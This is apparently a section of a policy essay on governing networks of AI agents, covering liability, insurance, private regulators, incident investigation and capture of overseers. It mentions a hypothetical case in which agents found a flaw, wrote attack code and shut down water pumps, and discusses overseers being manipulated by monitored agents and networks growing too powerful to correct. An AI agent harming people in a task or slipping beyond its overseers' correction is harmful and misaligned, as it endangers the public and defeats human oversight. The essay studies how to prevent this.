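When an employee's work causes harm, the victim can usually sue the company without proving which employee was at fault. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating some collectives of agents similarly, as single legal entities. They accept that this would require new legal and technical structures.

The comparison with a company works well for a group that somebody has registered and funded, but less well for a network that formed by itself, because that network has no assets, directors or official list of members. Company law also usually protects shareholders from the company's debts, so making the network a company could leave victims worse off.

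An ordinary partnership may be a better comparison. In many countries, people who run a business together for profit can become partners without registering anything, and each can be liable for all the partnership's debts. Partnership law could apply to companies whose agents regularly work together and share the proceeds. It probably wouldn't apply to the ten companies in the example, which only sold their services to the same customer.

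A court could also hold several companies responsible without treating them as one. Suppose it finds the ten developers equally at fault for $100 million in damage. One has $80 million and the other nine have $5 million each. If each owes only its own tenth, the victims recover $55 million. If each is liable for the full amount, the victims can recover all $100 million, but the richest company pays at least $55 million of it.

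This would give wealthy companies a strong reason to choose their agents' partners carefully. It might also lead them to stop working with outsiders and build closed swarms instead, in which case regulators would oversee fewer networks with more powerful owners.

The EU has already adopted joint liability for defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. When the technical evidence is too complex, courts can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so residents made ill by the water failure could claim but the utility could not.

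### Insurance and private regulators

Insurance would help when the company at fault can't pay. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to carry insurance that costs more for riskier work, and they want insurers to refuse agents without adequate controls. If a job has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $50 million loss, the fair price of full cover is $5,000. An operator that halved the risk by keeping agents away from live equipment would save $2,500 on each job.

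Insurance works best when accidents are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a $1 million loss. It can expect to pay about $10 million a year and will rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the agents run on the same model and fail together, the average is still $10 million a year, but in one year out of a hundred the insurer must pay $1 billion. Insurers would probably cap what they pay for such events, which would leave the most serious harms from a network largely uninsured. They would also have little past data for setting prices.

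Tomašev and colleagues also suggest regulatory markets, in which governments set safety goals and license private regulators to check that agents meet them. These regulators could compete to develop better tests and might adapt faster than a government agency. But regulators that AI companies choose and pay would have the same conflict of interest as certifiers, so the government would have to check their work and be ready to withdraw their licences.

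Among the federal proposals, the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on independent organisations to check models, while the SAFE AI Act has the government do its own testing. Hashim and colleagues also report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor hired by one developer would be well placed to examine that developer's swarm but would have no right to inspect other developers' agents.

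### Overseers and incident investigations

Tomašev and colleagues want several independent bodies with the authority to monitor whole markets of agents, investigate incidents and intervene. The overseers would be trained professionals, protected from being manipulated or overloaded by the agents they monitor. They would need the legal right to obtain records from every company involved and reliable methods for detecting new collective abilities.

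After an incident, investigators would have to work out how it happened. In the water case, they might proceed as follows:

1. They find the command that stopped the pumps and identify the agent that sent it.
2. They trace the attack code back to the agents that wrote it, and the flaw to the agent that found it.
3. They compare the orchestrator's instructions with what each agent received and did.
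4. They rerun the task in a sandbox, changing one agent or instruction at a time, to see which changes prevent the harm.

Each step needs logs of the agents' prompts and tool use as well as their final answers. The ten companies might store these in different formats or delete them within days. A common format and a minimum storage period would make the investigation much easier, but companies would then hold more private data that thieves could steal.

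Rerunning the task may not identify a single cause. If two agents found the same flaw independently, removing either one would change nothing, so both owners could claim that their agent made no difference. Courts already deal with similar cases, such as two fires that merge and destroy a house, and can hold both parties responsible if each contributed substantially. Results may also vary between reruns because models behave partly at random, so investigators would have to repeat each test many times.

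Foreign companies would make the investigation harder. The EU's AI Act can apply to a company outside the EU if people inside it use the system's output, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the RAISE Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. But a foreign company covered by these laws might still refuse to hand over its logs. Tomašev and colleagues call for common international standards so that dangerous agents have no safe haven. Such standards would take a long time to negotiate, and the owner of an open model could move to a country that had not joined.

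### Limits on power and the risk of capture

Some networks may become too powerful for any overseer to correct. Tomašev and colleagues propose extra checks, or a tax, for agents and owners that gather too much computing power or influence. A regulator could find them by looking for agents that many others depend on, then examining what tools and resources those agents control. SB 53 counts companies under common control together, and applying that method here would make it harder to avoid a limit by setting up subsidiaries. But a group of independent companies linked only by contracts could still become very powerful. Strict limits might also break up useful networks as well as dangerous ones.

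The overseer could itself become too powerful, or serve the wrong people. Companies usually know more about their systems than regulators do, and they can spend money to influence the rules. Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal AI bill to lawmakers when it leaked in October 2026. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after criticism from safety advocates. This shows how closely companies can shape proposals for their own oversight, although such lobbying isn't the same as controlling a regulator.

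Dividing authority would make capture harder. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes that separate institutions write the rules for agents, carry out the work and judge the results, so that no agent can approve its own actions. Ruan's foundation is developing a system based on this idea, with its own digital token, and the paper's main example is a design for settling cross-border payments. The paper is therefore better evidence that someone can specify such a system than that the system would resist a determined attempt at capture.

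The overseers' voting rule matters as much as their number. Suppose there are five overseers, each with an independent 10% chance of capture. If any one of them can halt the market, there is a 41% chance that at least one captured overseer could do so for bad reasons. If a halt needs three votes, the chance that captured overseers could order one falls to about 0.9%, but an honest overseer who notices a danger has to persuade two others. A compromise would let any overseer order a short pause and require a majority to extend it. These figures assume that the overseers are independent, which they would not be if all five relied on the same company's model to monitor the agents.
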